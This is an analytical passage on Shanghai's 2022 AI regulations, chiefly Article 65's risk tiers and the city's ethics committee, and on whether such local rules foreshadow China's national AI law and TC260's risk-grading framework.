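DigiChina's more recent forums include a few comments on local government, but none on the Shanghai regulations. In the *Forum* (2026) on the new national five-year plan, Angela Huyue Zhang, now at the University of Southern California, discusses two regulatory approaches the plan endorses. Under "trigger-based regulation", the government lets a technology develop and steps in once concrete risks appear. Under "sandbox regulation", the government has to act first because existing law blocks the product. Zhang's main example is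 driverless cars, which needed pilot zones and new rules on liability and insurance before they could use public roads. Robotaxis now run in more than 20 Chinese cities, and Zhang partly credits a political system that can quickly align legislation, official approvals and local experiments.

Zhang doesn't mention Shanghai, but Article 65 has elements of both approaches. "Post-control" for low- and medium-risk products resembles trigger-based regulation. The sandbox would help most with products that existing rules keep off the market, such as driverless cars, and much less with products like a shopping chatbot, which needs no pilot zone.

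DigiChina's *Forum* of July 2026 mentions Shanghai as the host of the World AI Conference and the seat of a new international AI organisation, but does not discuss its lawmaking. One comment is still relevant to Article 65, which makes "controllability" part of the compliance review. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing about a speech by Xi, points out that the word recurs throughout Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A Shanghai company preparing for a review would need to know which meaning the reviewer had in mind.

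The comments that affect cities most directly are about promoting AI. In the DigiChina forum on the five-year plan, Charles Sun of Yale writes that provincial and municipal governments have added their own incentives for using Chinese hardware. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that local governments rushed to build data centres, often without considering demand or the capacity of the local grid. She reads the plan as Beijing's attempt to regain control over where computing capacity gets built. Computing power is also one of the main things the 2022 regulations require Shanghai to provide, so Beijing may constrain the promotional half of the law before the city has used the risk tiers.

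## Do local rules like Shanghai's preview national policy?

Shanghai's rules on controlling AI probably did not preview national policy. Several national documents issued since 2022 resemble them, but nothing public shows that national officials drew on Shanghai's text, and most of the shared ideas were in national or foreign rules before Shanghai adopted its own. Concordia AI suggested in its report series on the state of AI safety in China that local measures can preview national ones, but it was writing about a different set of local documents.

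### Concordia's five layers

*The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) sorts the country's AI governance under five headings. *AI Policy in China*, a talk by Kwan Yee Ng based on that report, describes layers ranging from binding regulations to voluntary standards.

| Layer | What it does | Example | How binding it is on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| National guidance | Sets priorities for officials | The "AI+" initiative of 2024 | Not directly |
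| National regulations | Impose duties on particular services | The CAC's rules on generative AI | Binding |
| Ethics review | Has institutions examine risky projects | The national review system created in 2023 | Required for certain projects |
| Voluntary standards | Supply technical detail and tests | A February 2024 document on generative AI security | Optional on paper |
| Local government action | Promotes AI and sometimes regulates it | City and provincial policies on large models | Depends on the document |

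The distinction between binding and voluntary documents is less clear than the table suggests. The February 2024 document came from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Zhou, Ng and Tse expect it to guide the security assessments that the Interim Measures require. In one of its tests, a developer samples at least 4,000 items of training data, and 96% of them must comply. The test is optional, but a company that ignored it might have trouble passing a required assessment.

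The Shanghai regulations belong in the fifth layer because a city made them. That layer includes both laws and policy documents, and the regulations are law, so they legally rank above a voluntary standard. In practice the standard may well carry more weight, because a developer can fail TC260's test, while Shanghai has published no procedure for the compliance review in Article 65.

### Which Shanghai policy Concordia meant

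Zhou, Ng and Tse never name the 2022 regulations. Their section on local government covers policies on large models or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most tasks. They write that Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong all issued such policies in the year before May 2024.

Concordia commented on Shanghai's measures for large models, which were published in November 2023 and cover 2023 to 2025. City departments issued these measures, whereas the city's legislature passed the 2022 regulations. The two are easy to confuse because both promote AI, but Concordia's comments aren't about the risk tiers or the ethics committee in the 2022 regulations.

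The choice follows from Concordia's focus on "frontier AI", which Zhou, Ng and Tse define as highly capable general-purpose models plus narrower systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. They leave out low-risk narrow systems and AI security in the sense of protecting AI systems from attack.

The Shanghai legislature wrote the regulations before ChatGPT came out, and had a much wider range of technology in mind than Concordia's report covers. Article 65 might apply to software that marks possible tumours on a scan or ranks job applicants, which the report would mostly leave out. The report's omission of the regulations therefore isn't a judgement that they are unimportant.

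The first edition of the report, from October 2023, had a similar focus. Its executive summary discusses the algorithm registry, ethics reviews and a scholars' draft of a national AI law, but not local rules. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition on 14 July 2026. The claim about local rules discussed below dates from 2024.

### What the claim amounts to

Zhou, Ng and Tse write that the safety measures in local policies "could foreshadow national policies", because China commonly tries policies locally first. They group those measures into seven kinds, including safety testing, watermarking, early warning of risks and supervision before a model is released. Ng found large-model or AGI policies in six provincial jurisdictions and describes them as mainly about development. Ng adds that a local trial has to be seen as successful before Beijing takes it up.

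The claim had some support at the time. Ng reports that a senior National People's Congress official had suggested a preference for testing policies locally and using existing rules flexibly over immediately passing national legislation. Local rules were therefore worth watching if Beijing was waiting to see what worked.

One of the best-known cases of a local rule previewing national policy also comes from Shanghai. In 2013 the city's new free-trade zone, which the central government had approved as an experiment, introduced China's first negative list for foreign investment. The central government extended the list to other zones in 2015 and had a nationwide list by 2018. By then officials had applied the first list to investors for years, so Beijing had some evidence of how it worked.

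Article 65 has produced no comparable experience, so national officials would learn very little from Shanghai about whether list management works. National drafters could still have borrowed the wording, but they would have been copying an untested text rather than scaling up a successful trial.

The promotional half of the law is a better candidate for a trial, because it has at least coincided with measurable growth. According to Xinhua Daily Telegraph, the output of Shanghai's AI industry grew from 380 billion yuan in 2022 to more than 637 billion in 2025. These figures don't show how much of the growth came from the regulations rather than the worldwide AI boom, but officials looking for a success to copy might accept them anyway.

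### Scholars' drafts of a national AI law

The Chinese government announced plans for a national AI law in June 2023, and several groups of scholars have since written their own drafts. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) published a "Model Law" that August and a second version in April 2024. Another group, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published its draft in March 2024.

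The CASS draft bears the clearest resemblance to Shanghai's regulations. It would require a permit for AI on a negative list and lighter registration for the rest, whereas Shanghai's Article 9 only tells departments to explore making such a list. But the CASS scholars had more obvious models at the national level. China had used a national negative list for market access since 2018, and the draft's permit system builds on the CAC's algorithm registry.

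Other provisions in the CASS and Zhang Linghan drafts have no counterpart in Shanghai's regulations. Between them, the drafts include licences for certain risky models, a new national AI agency, fines, and special oversight of foundation models above a certain size. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which developers build other products.

A closer match would still have been weak evidence about national policy, because the drafts are proposals from academics. Officials do pay attention to them, though that doesn't commit their agencies to anything. Zhou, Ng and Tse report that the CAC, two ministries and the legislature's legal affairs commission attended a meeting that discussed Zhang Linghan's draft.

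### National risk grading

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which TC260 released in September 2025, is the most tempting comparison because it grades AI by risk. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treat it as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers think about AI risk. They emphasise the growing concern it reflects about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. Neither concern appears in the Shanghai regulations.

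SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on where people use the AI, how widely they use it, and how intelligent it is. The first version of the framework, from 2024, graded AI systems but not AI risks.

Article 65 is much cruder, with two tiers and no factors for sorting products into them. Shenzhen's regulations do name factors, including use and scope of influence, so if either city previewed the national grading, it was more likely Shenzhen.

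Still, TC260 could have drawn on national rules rather than either city's. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect more than six months before Shanghai legislated, already called for regulators to grade algorithm providers by factors such as the number of users and the ability to sway public opinion. China has also long sorted computer systems into five levels of security protection, and TC260 writes standards for that scheme. The framework's five levels probably come more from that scheme than from Shanghai's tiers.

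When Shanghai's legislators wrote Article 65, they could have drawn on the same national rules, or on the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act, which sorted AI by risk. A shared source would explain the resemblance without any influence from Shanghai on Beijing.

The framework isn't binding either. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has been cautious about new binding rules since the generative AI rules, and keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates. The third version of the framework came out in September 2026. SESEC also mentions that TC260 is preparing a separate standard for classifying and grading uses of AI, which could eventually give companies more practical guidance than Article 65 does.

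### The Cybersecurity Law and ethics review

The national legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. It added an article under which the state supports AI research, training data and computing power, and improves ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article is too general to trace to a particular city. It combines promotion and control, as Shanghai's law does, but so did the State Council's 2017 AI plan, and the article has no risk tiers, negative list or ethics committee.

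Shanghai's ethics committee does a different job from the national system of AI ethics review, for which ten agencies issued measures in April 2026. Shanghai's committee advises the whole city and can't reject anything. In the national system, an institution such as a university or company examines particular projects for ethical risk. Under the general measures of 2023, the institution's committee can reject a project, and activities on an official list also need a second review by outside experts.

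The official national list is closer to Article 65 than to Article 66 because it singles out high-risk work for extra scrutiny. That work includes developing highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. A company developing such a system can check its project against the national list, but can't do the same under Shanghai's rules.

Shanghai's committee was more likely a response to Beijing's guidelines than a preview of the system that followed. Shanghai's regulations came a year before the general measures, but six months after the central party and government offices issued guidelines on the ethics of science and technology in March 2022. In those guidelines, the offices told institutions working on AI in sensitive areas to set up ethics committees, and called for a national list of high-risk activities.

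Someone in Beijing probably read the Shanghai regulations, but that alone wouldn't show that the regulations influenced national policy. Stronger evidence would be drafting notes that cite Shanghai, a national law that repeats an unusual phrase from its regulations, or a national study of how its tiers worked. The "necessity, legitimacy and controllability" test in Article 65 is distinctive enough to look for in a future national law, although each word on its own is common in Chinese regulation.

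### Cities following cities

The evidence that local AI laws spread to other cities is somewhat better. Xiamen and Hangzhou both published draft AI industry regulations for comment in July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly digest, *人工智能月刊* (2026). Xiamen's title is the same as Shenzhen's except for the city name. GMT8 Press' *In 2026, Beijing plans to enact regulations* (2026) reported that Beijing's municipal legislature planned to write AI industry regulations during 2026.

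The laws' titles are weak evidence that local rules preview national policy, because Chinese local laws follow standard formulas and cities have their own reasons to attract AI companies. But cities compete for the same companies, and a legislature that wants a promotion law can copy two examples from 2022.

National leaders have encouraged this kind of copying. Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026) recounts that Xi Jinping, visiting Shanghai in April 2025, urged the city to lead in AI development and governance, "thus setting an example for other regions". He asked Shanghai to sum up its experience in nurturing the AI industry. His remarks fit the promotional articles better than the risk tiers, and they cast Shanghai as a model for other places, which isn't quite the same as a testing ground for national law.

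### Where the law stands in late 2026

China still has no national AI law, and progress toward one has been slow. Zhou, Ng and Tse point out that after the June 2023 announcement, two planning documents from the national legislature didn't mention the law directly. The State Council's 2024 plan then listed it as under preparation.

Chinese officials spoke more urgently about AI legislation in 2026. In March, Zhao Leji, who chairs the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, promised more research on it, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). In July the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, said it would speed up the AI law.

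On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, gave more detail at a press conference covered by Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang said the government would speed up a "basic, comprehensive" AI law and separately improve legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Wang also promised to review China's experience of governing AI systematically. That review could include Shanghai and Shenzhen, but Wang didn't mention any city.

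Scholars are still proposing versions of the law. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a third draft, from Nanjing University, as a short "basic law" that would set out principles and leave the details to later regulations. Caixin reported on another draft, from Zhejiang University, in October. If the government chose something like the Nanjing model, companies might get general principles first and have to wait for the procedures, as they have in Shanghai.

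There is no public sign that Shanghai has revised or replaced its own AI regulations. The five regulations and decisions that the city's legislature passed in November concern development zones, commercial mediation, technology transfer, urban agriculture and taxis (Wang Haiyan 2026, *助力上海“五个中心”建设 市人大常委会会议表决通过5件法规和决定等*). None of the drafts named in Jiefang Daily's account of the September session was about AI either.

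Shanghai could still be preparing a revision. The city party committee's resolution of 24 July called for better testing of AI, stronger safety supervision and improved legal safeguards for innovation, but did not mention the 2022 regulations. Shanghai may also prefer to wait for Beijing, because a national law with its own risk levels would override any part of Article 65 that contradicted it.
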